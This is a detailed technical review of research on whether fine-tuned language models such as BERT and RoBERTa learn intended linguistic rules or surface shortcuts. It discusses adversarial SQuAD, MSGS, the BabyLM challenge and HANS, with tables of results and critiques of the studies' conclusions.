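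The table gives F1 scores for the largest random and distractor samples and for the best result with selected examples. TriviaQA is a separate set of trivia questions that none of the models trained on.

| Added examples | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Adversarial, sentences shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 at random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
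| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 with the most variable scores | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The selected examples gave the best scores on both adversarial tests, with 200 fewer examples than the other samples. The TriviaQA results do not support Chen and Tanrikulu's conclusion that the method improves the model without making it less general. All three fine-tuned models did worse on TriviaQA than the original model, and the one trained on the selected examples lost 2.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the one trained on the random sample. TriviaQA also gives the most reliable comparison, since the adversarial tests may include questions from the fine-tuning samples.

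The figure of 500 examples also understates how much labelled data the method needs. Chen and Tanrikulu first had to train a model on the whole adversarial set to find the most variable questions, so someone following their procedure needs all the labelled examples before choosing any.

### Tests on datasets that other researchers built

A drop on TriviaQA shows that a model has lost some of an old ability, but not whether it can apply what it has just learned to new material. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) warns that comparisons of training methods often measure whether models keep old abilities, which it calls retention, and not whether they acquire new generalization.

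Several applied studies report that models trained on the added examples did worse on other data. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 examples of each of five kinds of edit, average accuracy on the edited test sets rose by 8.5 points, but accuracy on InfoTabS's test set of tables from other domains fell from 62.3% to 59.2%. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) found that training search systems on synthetic examples of negation helped with negation but lowered performance on MSMarco, a general search benchmark.

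*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) tested more directly whether models had learned negation itself. Rezaei and Blanco used rules to add or remove "not", "n't" or "never" in Wikipedia sentences, then further pretrained BERT and RoBERTa on tasks built from the edited sentences. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence was the real continuation of the one before it or a version with the negation reversed. They then tested the models on nine existing benchmarks, most of them built by other researchers. The largest, CondaQA, contains more than 200 expressions of negation, including "a lack of" and "refuse", whereas the training rules used only three.

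Accuracy on CondaQA rose by 1.8 to 9.1 points, so some of the benefit carried over to material unlike the training data. CondaQA asks the same question about a passage and about edited versions of it, and "group consistency" counts a question as correct only if the model gets every version right. This stricter score barely changed for the smaller BERT model, which started at 3.4% and reached at most 3.6%, but it rose from 3.6% to as much as 11.1% for the larger one. These models trained on between 500,000 and a million sentence pairs, so the gains are weak evidence of what they knew beforehand.

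Success on one outside dataset may not predict success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 ordinary NLI examples and tested them on seven other NLI datasets. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI examples, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

They also measured whether scores on different datasets improve together during fine-tuning. A model that is getting better at the task overall tends to improve on every dataset, so they first estimated its expected score on each outside dataset from its current score on the training task. They then correlated the differences between actual and expected scores across datasets. For some models, doing better than expected on one dataset went with doing better than expected on another, but for other models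 the correlation between the same two datasets was negative. They found no consistent pattern by model size, family or training set.

### When a failure to transfer is itself misleading

A poor result on changed test data can also come from something that never varied in training. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a card game where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained this. After supervised fine-tuning (training on examples with correct answers), success under the new rule fell from 11.5% to 3.4%. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when a checker accepts its own answer, success rose from 11.5% to 15.0%. Chu and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning tends to make models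 memorize.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They gave models a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. In most cases the models scored about as well as on the original task, so they could still play the game but were not following the new rule. The card values had been the same in every training prompt, so the models could succeed without using them. When Lin and colleagues varied the values during training and stated them in each prompt, the models did much better on values they had not seen.

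They also tested numbers from 14 to 19, which never appeared in training. Models trained only on final answers did markedly worse on these, much as BERT had on new number ranges. Training on worked solutions improved the results considerably. These models are far newer than BERT and the task is different, but the comparison suggests that transfer to new numbers depends partly on the form of the training examples.

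*Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on sums that follow false rules of arithmetic. The models then applied these rules to word problems, generally with over 80% accuracy. The paper presents this as evidence that the models were using a mechanism for arithmetic they already had. The result shows transfer from bare sums to word problems, which differs from transfer to unfamiliar numbers.

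### Designing the test

A test of transfer has to distinguish learning the intended rule from learning shortcuts that the added examples allow. For number pairs, the likely shortcuts are memorizing the pairs and learning the order of familiar numbers. A researcher could train one copy of the model on numbers from 30 to 49 and another on numbers from 2 to 999 with some left out, then test both on the omitted numbers. If only the second copy succeeds, the first copy failed because its examples covered too narrow a range. If both fail, training a third copy on the omitted numbers would show whether the model can handle them at all. Rozen and colleagues made this third comparison for syntax, by training on complex sentences as well as simple ones, but in the range test they trained only on numbers from 30 to 49.

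Templates should also differ between training and test, as they do in Warstadt and colleagues' out-of-domain tests. The method of writing hypotheses should change as well, since the dative experiment kept it fixed. A result should count as evidence that the model learned the phenomenon only if it beats the scores of simple rules, such as the one that looks only at "more than" and "less than".

The reverse check is to keep the training pattern and change the meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) keeps the grammatical pattern of the training examples but replaces their words with synonyms, antonyms or nonsense. A model that still gives its trained answer to the nonsense is probably responding to the pattern.

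Independently built datasets are a useful further check, but they can't replace controlled splits because they differ from the training examples in many ways at once, which makes a failure on one of them hard to explain. Boglioni and colleagues' results are a good reason to use several of these datasets and report each score separately, because an average can hide a dataset on which the model scores no better than chance.

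## Mixing contrary examples into ambiguous training data

Most of the experiments described so far began with ordinary datasets such as MNLI and SQuAD, which were not designed to be ambiguous between two particular rules. A researcher can instead choose two rules, write training examples that all fit both, fine-tune a model on those examples, and test it on sentences where the rules give different answers. The researcher can then include a measured share of contrary examples in the training set.

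McCoy, Frank and Linzen applied the ambiguous part of this design to English question formation, using training examples that fit both "move the main auxiliary" and "move the first auxiliary". Their networks had no pretraining, so a consistent preference for either rule had to come from the network's design. According to Warstadt and colleagues, networks with a built-in tree structure favoured the structural rule, unlike networks that treat a sentence as a plain sequence. Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, ran related tests on BERT and found that it had probably acquired a preference for structural rules from pretraining. The next question was how much pretraining a model needs to acquire this preference.

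### Nine features and twenty tasks

Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS, pronounced "messages"). Each task is to give a single sentence a yes-or-no label, which depends on one of nine features. Five are surface features, which involve only the words "the" and "a", the order and number of words, or capital letters. The other four are linguistic features, which require some knowledge of verb forms, parts of speech or sentence structure.

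| Feature | Type | The answer is "yes" if the sentence | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | surface | begins with "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Length | surface | exceeds a set number of words | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Lexical content | surface | contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Relative position | surface | has "the" before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
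| Orthography | surface | is in title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |
| Morphology | linguistic | has an irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Syntactic category | linguistic | has an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Syntactic construction | linguistic | has the "control" construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
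| Syntactic position | linguistic | has a main verb ending in "-ing" | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |

In a control construction such as "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. In "Sue is likely to sleep", "likely" describes the whole event of Sue sleeping. The two sentences have the same pattern of words, so a model must have learned something about "eager" and "likely" to distinguish them.

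Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks, with 50,000 sentences each. In the training data for a task, the two features always occur together. The linguistic feature is the target feature, and the surface feature is the spurious one. Nine unambiguous control tasks (unrelated to the control construction), one per feature with 30,000 sentences each, check that a model can learn each feature on its own.

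Warstadt and colleagues left out several other features that most of their models could not learn even from unambiguous training data. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, which only the model with the most pretraining learned.

### One full set of sentences

A program generates the sentences for the ambiguous tasks in sets of eight. Each set covers every combination of three properties: whether the linguistic feature is present, whether the surface feature is present, and whether the sentence comes from the training templates or from a separate group of templates. The set below is from the task that pairs syntactic position with lexical content.

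| Use | Templates | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous training | training | yes | yes | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. |
| Ambiguous training | training | no | no | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. |
| Contrary examples | training | yes | no | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. |
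| Contrary examples | training | no | yes | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. |
| Test | new | yes | no | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. |
| Test | new | no | yes | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. |
| Auxiliary test | new | yes | yes | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. |
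| Auxiliary test | new | no | no | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. |

A model that sees only the first two rows could learn to check whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or whether the sentence contains the word "the". Every sentence in the set contains exactly one "-ing" verb, so a model using the "-ing" rule has to identify the main verb rather than check for "-ing" anywhere.

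The contrary examples come from both rows where the two rules disagree. They therefore also exclude the rule "answer yes when both features are present", because the third row has the answer "yes" but does not contain "the".

The test sentences come from templates that were not used in training. Warstadt and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers can reach perfect scores on arbitrary tasks with random labels if the training and test data come from the same source. For features that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the training and test sentences also use different words.

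The auxiliary sentences show whether a model can cope with the new templates, since both rules give the same answer on them. They can also reveal that a model learned neither rule. For example, a model might learn from this set that the answer is "yes" when the *first* verb ends in "-ing". This rule fits all four sentences from the training templates and gives the same wrong answers on the two test sentences as looking for "the", so from the test alone, the model would seem to have followed the surface rule. On the auxiliary sentences, however, the first-verb rule gives two wrong answers, while the surface rule gives two right ones. Warstadt and colleagues varied the position of the clauses across templates, which makes this rule less likely, but other unplanned rules could have the same effect.

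### The linguistic bias score

The linguistic bias score summarizes a model's answers on the test sentences. It is the Matthews correlation between those answers and the labels that the linguistic rule assigns. With "yes" as the positive answer, TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong "yes" and "no" answers:

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

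Suppose a model answers 200 test sentences from the task above, with these invented results:

| Test sentences | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with an "-ing" main verb and no "the" | 80 (TP) | 20 (FN) |
| 100 with "the" and no "-ing" main verb | 30 (FP) | 70 (TN) |

The top of the fraction is 80 × 70 − 30 × 20 = 5,000. The bottom is √(110 × 100 × 100 × 90), or about 9,950, so the score is about 0.50. The model gave the linguistic answer 150 times and the surface answer 50 times.

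A model that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule gets every answer wrong and scores −1. On an ordinary test with two equally common labels, a useless model would score around zero. Here, a score near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may be guessing or following each rule about half the time. It may also have learned to answer "yes" only when both features are present. No test sentence has both, so it would answer "no" every time. The formula's denominator would then be zero, and by convention the score is 0.

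### Thirteen models and four doses

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the published RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at about 30 billion words.

They fine-tuned each model on each of the 9 control tasks and each of the 20 ambiguous tasks. For the ambiguous tasks, contrary examples made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set (0, 10, 30 or 100 examples in 10,000). They ran every combination at three learning rates, for a total of 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 runs per model and 3,471 across the thirteen models.

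Before comparing preferences, they excluded runs in which the model might not have been able to use one of the two features. If a model scored below 0.7 on a feature's control task at a given learning rate, they dropped its results at that rate for every ambiguous task with that feature. Most models scored close to 1 on most control tasks, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the ones for syntactic category and syntactic construction.

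| Pretraining text | Overall preference with no contrary examples | Dose at which the linguistic rule overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | surface | no complete switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million words | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | mixed, with some linguistic bias | already partway through the switch at 0% |

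Without any contrary examples, most models chose the linguistic rule over sentence length. They strongly favoured title case over the linguistic features, and also favoured the presence or order of "the" and "a" over them, though less strongly. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually chose the linguistic feature over the presence of "the" without contrary examples. These are overall patterns across the tasks, and results for individual pairs of features varied a good deal.

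The models differed widely when irregular verbs were paired with title case. RoBERTa-base adopted the linguistic rule when only 0.1% of the training examples, ten in 10,000, were contrary examples. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words did so reliably only at 1%. The 1-million-word models eventually stopped following title case but never adopted the verb rule, so a model can give up a shortcut without learning the intended rule.

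RoBERTa-base must have learned which English verbs are irregular during pretraining, because ten examples could not have taught it this and the test used verbs that were not in the training data. The other 9,990 examples also fit the verb rule, so they gave the model plenty of training on it. The ten added evidence that the verb rule was the right one when the verbs and the capital letters indicated different labels.

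Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features from fairly little text but need far more before they tend to rely on them. The control scores support the first claim for most of the features. The comparison behind the second claim has some weak points. The 1-million-word models had 45 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while all the others had 125 million, and they were much worse at predicting text. Their size may therefore partly explain their failure to switch. Only one model was pretrained on the largest amount of text, and that text included news and web pages that the others never saw.

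The exclusions also mean that the overall figures for small and large models can cover different tasks, since a small model loses up to ten of its twenty tasks if it fails the controls for syntactic category and syntactic construction. The three runs for each model, task and dose use different learning rates, so they give no estimate of how much results vary by chance. *More Room for Language* (2024), which used MSGS to compare other models, reports 20 runs per model for each pair of features.

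### Why a small dose can rank the models

Without contrary examples, all twelve models that Warstadt and colleagues pretrained usually chose the surface rule, so the models can be ranked only by how many contrary examples they needed before they switched.

At a dose of 0.1% contrary examples, the surface rule still gives the right answer for 9,990 of the 10,000 training examples. A model can fit the other ten by memorizing them, so training puts little pressure on it to change its rule. At 1%, there are a hundred exceptions, which are harder to memorize. A model that switches at 0.1% therefore needed less pressure to adopt the linguistic rule than one that switches only at 1%.

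The experiment tested too few doses to rank the models precisely. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models both switch somewhere between 30 and 100 contrary examples, so we can't tell whether ten times as much text changed the dose they needed. Testing 50 and 75 examples might have separated them. We also don't know what dose the 1-million-word models would need, because they might have completed the switch at 2% or not at all.

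The switching dose depends on how easily the model can detect each feature as well as on which feature it prefers. The control tasks account for this only roughly, because two models can both score above 0.7 on a control even if the feature is much harder for one of them to learn.

### Narrow features and artificial sentences

MSGS represents broad categories with one or two words or a single construction. For example, "morphology" in the dataset means irregular past-tense verbs such as "slept", rather than plural present-tense verbs such as "meow". A model that favours this feature over title case may not favour other kinds of morphology. Warstadt and colleagues say the set is too limited for strong conclusions about which linguistic features RoBERTa favours.

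The templates produce odd sentences, such as one about a lawyer sinking all the canoes. Warstadt and colleagues argue that this should not matter, because none of the nine features depends on whether a sentence is plausible. That is true of the correct labels but less certain for the models' behaviour, since pretraining text contains few sentences like these and a model may parse unfamiliar sentences less reliably. In the controls, most models could still detect most features in such sentences, which is somewhat reassuring.

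The training data are also tidier than natural datasets. In the zero-dose tasks, the surface feature predicts the label perfectly, whereas a few examples in MNLI contradict the word-overlap shortcut. The nonzero doses are closer to MNLI, and the 0.1% dose is slightly higher than MNLI's share of such examples.

A preference measured on MSGS may not carry over to harder tasks. RoBERTa-base shows some linguistic bias on MSGS, yet similar models still rely on shortcuts in NLI. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that this is because deciding whether one sentence entails another requires a combination of syntax, meaning and world knowledge. Learning to represent entailment and rely on it probably takes more text than learning to detect a main verb ending in "-ing".

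### MSGS in the BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, invites teams to pretrain language models on about as much text as a child encounters. The limit is 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, by the organizers (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), reports the results of the first edition. MSGS was one of the hidden tasks and counted for 20% of the overall score. The organizers released these tasks two weeks before the deadline so that teams could not build their models around them.

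The challenge used only part of the dataset. According to *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), the organizers kept three linguistic features (syntactic category, construction and position) and two surface features (lexical content and relative position), which give six ambiguous tasks and five control tasks. This selection was hard for small models because two of the three linguistic features are the ones that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had failed to learn reliably in 2020. It also left out morphology, which *More Room for Language* describes as the easiest linguistic feature to detect.

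Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues describe fine-tuning on ambiguous data only, with no contrary examples mixed in. The evaluation then took less computation, since each additional amount of contrary examples tested requires another round of fine-tuning, but it lost the measurement that had distinguished small models from one another.

The published averages are also easy to misread, because they probably include the five control tasks. The organizers give one MSGS score per model, the mean over its subtasks. *Mini Minds* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2023) lists 11 MSGS tasks in the evaluation and reports control scores above 0.9 for all its models, except on the control construction, and lower scores on the ambiguous tasks. A model that always followed the surface rule but passed every control would average (5 × 1 + 6 × −1) / 11, or about −0.09, which looks like no preference.

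The same arithmetic gives a lower limit for each model's average on the six ambiguous tasks. No control score can exceed 1, so if the reported mean is *m*, the ambiguous average is at least (11*m* − 5) / 6.

| Model | Pretraining text | Reported MSGS average | Lowest possible average on ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 | 0.03 |
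| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.29 | −0.30 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 | −0.36 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | 0.24 | −0.39 |

ELC-BERT won the 10-million-word and 100-million-word tracks, and Contextualizer won a third track that also allowed data other than text. The organizers included Llama 2 and RoBERTa-base for comparison.

The calculation helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the results for ELC-BERT. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the 100-million-word version weakly favoured syntactic rules, while the 10-million-word version and the large majority of entries followed surface ones. The smaller version's reported average of 0.29 seems to show that it favoured syntactic rules too. If that average includes the controls, though, its score on the ambiguous tasks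 was below zero unless its control scores averaged less than about 0.64. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023), which describes another entry, plots the control and ambiguous tasks separately because the combined scores give a poorer view of how the models behave.

Contextualizer and the larger ELC-BERT score above zero whether or not the averages include the controls. These two results weaken the idea that a linguistic bias needs more than a billion words of text. However, both models trained on their text many times. ELC-BERT trained for more than 450 epochs on the 100-million-word corpus, and Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues estimate that it processed about as many training samples as BERT did. Contextualizer trained on new samples made by recombining chunks of its text 40 times. The amount of training may therefore matter as well as the amount of distinct text.

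Llama 2 trained on far more text than RoBERTa-base but scored almost the same, which conflicts with the simple version of the 2020 result. Because the two models also differ in design and size, the comparison doesn't show that additional text has no effect, but it does show that additional text alone doesn't guarantee a strong linguistic bias.

All these scores also depend on the fine-tuning settings. Teams could choose these freely, so they could in principle have picked the ones that gave the highest linguistic score. The 2020 experiment used the same three learning rates for every model, so its comparison between models is more reliable.

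### After the first challenge

The second BabyLM Challenge did not include MSGS. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) list the previous year's grammar and language-understanding tests and a new hidden task on world knowledge called EWoK. They say they chose the new hidden tasks to capture abilities that the public tests did not cover, but their description of the evaluation does not explain why they removed MSGS. They may have done so partly to save computation, since MSGS required eleven fine-tuned copies of each model. Most of the remaining tests require no fine-tuning because they compare the probabilities that a model assigns to different sentences.

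*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official tests for 2026, and MSGS is not among them either. Publications from 2025 and 2026 have so far mostly reinterpreted the older scores. The findings paper dated 2025 reports entries from 2023, and Bazin and colleagues ran no new experiments. Since 2025, the challenge has also limited training to 10 epochs, which would rule out ELC-BERT's training schedule. The best MSGS scores from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what a model would achieve under the current rules.

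Bazin and colleagues review newer evidence on question formation, the problem that McCoy, Frank and Linzen began with. Yedetore and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to follow the structural rule. Yang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance at choosing the grammatical question from a pair, and that those trained on 50 million words failed in much the same way as those trained on 10 million. The test on pairs shows whether a model has learned the structural rule from ordinary text, but not which rule a model would follow after training on examples that fit both that rule and a competing one.

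Bazin and colleagues conclude from results like these that language models "systematically align with surface over hierarchical generalization". That is too strong even for small models, because the same paper reports a weak syntactic preference in the larger ELC-BERT. The evidence supports the narrower claim that models trained on 100 million words or less usually follow surface rules. The BabyLM results don't show how many contrary examples it would take to change that.

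## Whether counterexamples teach a better rule or another shortcut

In MSGS, a model that stops following the surface rule has one obvious alternative. In ordinary language, it has many, so contrary examples may move it to another shortcut instead of the intended rule. Researchers have studied this most closely for the word-overlap shortcut in NLI, where the usual test is HANS.

### The three shortcuts in HANS

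HANS covers three versions of the word-overlap shortcut, each narrower than the one above it in the table. The last two columns give the accuracy of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI when the hypothesis follows from the premise and when it does not.

| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis | Pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs for / against | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
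| is an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

About 89% of the MNLI pairs with complete overlap are labeled "entailment". For the two narrower shortcuts, the figure is about 95%. A model that always answers "entailment" for such pairs is therefore rarely wrong in training.

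HANS removes this imbalance. It has 30 templates with 1,000 pairs each, and half of the ten templates for each shortcut produce entailed pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model can't get the answers by ruling out implausible sentences, such as one in which a book reads a student.

### Training on HANS-like examples

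When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed. Decomposable Attention, which has no information about word order, reached only 26% on the lexical-overlap pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

BERT might have memorized the 30 templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six templates and testing on those. The table shows some of BERT's results. The number to the left of each arrow is its accuracy after training on MNLI alone.

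| Templates left out of training | Not entailed | Entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("probably" / "certainly") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clauses after a verb ("said that" / "remembered that") | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clauses after a conjunction ("unless" / "because") | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
| Passives | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

The adverb result is good evidence of transfer because accuracy is high in both columns. The perfect score on "unless" isn't good evidence, since after the extra training BERT also classified "because the banker ran" as not implying that the banker ran. BERT distinguished "unless" from "because" better before that training.

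The passives are the clearest case where BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut from the contrary examples themselves. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues added only passives that were not entailed. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". In another experiment, they added only entailed passives, and BERT made the opposite mistake.

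Some of the benefit carried over to a dataset with different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS, comparatives such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". On non-entailed pairs, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Its accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so the improvement did not come from answering "entailment" less often on both kinds of pair.

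### Two explanations for BERT's failure

These results came from adding 30,000 examples, so they are weak evidence of what BERT knew beforehand. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) used far fewer to compare two explanations. The "representational inadequacy" hypothesis is that pretraining did not give BERT the syntactic information it needs, so it would have to learn each construction from many examples. The "missed connection" hypothesis is that BERT has this information but did not learn from MNLI that it matters for this task. If so, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should extend to other constructions.

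Min and colleagues made sentence pairs by swapping the subject and object of simple sentences from MNLI. For example, one pair had the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with a label meaning "not entailed". They added 101, 405 (about 0.1% of MNLI) or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each amount.

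| HANS pairs with lexical overlap | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped (not entailed) | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| All non-entailed pairs | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| All entailed pairs | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

The baseline of 28% is higher than the 16% in the HANS study because it averages 100 training runs, whose results vary considerably. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. As a control, Min and colleagues also added pairs with randomly ordered words and random labels, which gave no improvement.

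Accuracy on entailed pairs fell by 19 points, so part of the gain on non-entailed pairs came from a general shift towards answering "not entailed". That shift cannot explain the whole gain, because BERT also became better at telling the two kinds apart. Before the extra training, it answered "entailment" on 96% of entailed pairs and 72% of non-entailed pairs, a difference of 24 points. With 1,215 added pairs, the rates were 77% and 27%, a difference of 50 points, about twice as large.

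The next table applies the same calculation to different constructions. "Separation" is the difference in percentage points, and "after" means with 1,215 added pairs.

| HANS pairs | Not entailed, before → after | Entailed, before → after | Separation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 41 → 75 |
| Relative clauses | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 32 → 72 |
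| "And" phrases | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 28 → 47 |
| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 1 → −20 |
| All subsequence pairs | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 4 → 8 |
| All constituent pairs | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 12 → 15 |

Min and colleagues conclude that the missed-connection hypothesis holds for the constructions that improved without appearing in the added examples. They suggest that BERT may lack the representation it needs for passives. They report a moderate improvement on subsequences, but the separation suggests that most of it came from BERT answering "entailment" less often.

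### A simpler rule that fits most of these results

The separation is negative on passives, which means BERT answered "entailment" more often when that answer was wrong than when it was right. A model that knew nothing about passives would score around zero, so missing knowledge does not explain the negative score.

In every added pair, the nouns had switched sides of the verb and the label was "not entailed". A model could fit all of these pairs with a surface rule, answering "not entailed" whenever a noun that comes after the verb in the premise comes before it in the hypothesis. Judging from the published example sentences, this rule also gives the right answer for the non-entailed pairs with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and "and" phrases. For instance, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists", where "presidents" has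 moved from after the verb to before it.

The rule gives the wrong answer on passives. It rejects the inference from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", which is valid, because the nouns have swapped places around the verb. It also accepts the inference from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers", where the nouns keep their places but the second sentence does not follow. The rule predicts little change on subsequence and constituent pairs, where no noun moves relative to its verb.

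The surface rule does not explain every result. Accuracy on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary" rose from 2% to 50%, though no noun moves to the other side of the verb. Accuracy also fell on entailed "and" phrases, where the order stays the same. BERT may have learned a mixture of this rule and something better. Even the surface rule requires finding the verb and keeping track of the nouns, and 405 examples could hardly have taught BERT to do that from scratch. The experiment therefore still shows that BERT brought relevant knowledge from pretraining, but it is weaker evidence that this knowledge was an understanding of subjects and objects.

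Contrary examples in which the sentence with swapped nouns *is* entailed would help to show whether models learn a better rule or another shortcut. One of Min and colleagues' other training sets included some. It combined swapped sentences with passive versions of sentences, some entailed and some not. With 405 of these mixed examples, BERT scored 64% on non-entailed overlap pairs and 92% on entailed ones. That is a separation of 56 points, compared with 48 for the same number of purely swapped examples. Min and colleagues describe the purely swapped set as more effective, but it was more effective only on the non-entailed pairs.

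### Whether fine-tuning itself introduces the shortcut

According to the missed-connection hypothesis, fine-tuning on MNLI fails to bring out something BERT learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning might also damage something that already worked. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) investigated this second possibility in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* by testing RoBERTa-large before any fine-tuning. They placed a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no". They then fine-tuned it in the same format on 16 to 512 ordinary examples per label.

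The table covers three tasks, each followed by a challenge dataset with high word overlap. The Quora task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The Quora and PAWS scores are F1, and the others are accuracies.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After 512 examples per label | The same, with a penalty on changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
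| SNLI (another NLI dataset) | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |
| Quora question pairs | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |

With more fine-tuning data, accuracy on HANS's lexical-overlap pairs fell below 10% for non-entailed pairs and reached 100% for entailed ones. After the first few passes over the same examples, further passes made little difference, so the cause was probably the number of examples and not the amount of training. The penalty in the last column grows with the squared distance between each weight and its pretrained value. It preserved much of the original HANS score while slightly lowering the MNLI score, which supports the idea that fine-tuning was overwriting something in the pretrained model.

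The scores before fine-tuning can mislead because Utama and colleagues got a two-way answer for HANS by adding the probabilities of "maybe" and "no" and comparing the sum with the probability of "yes". A model that found all three equally likely would therefore always answer "not entailed" and score 100% on the pairs that expose the shortcut. But it would score only 50% on HANS as a whole, so 62.6% does indicate some ability to tell the pairs apart.

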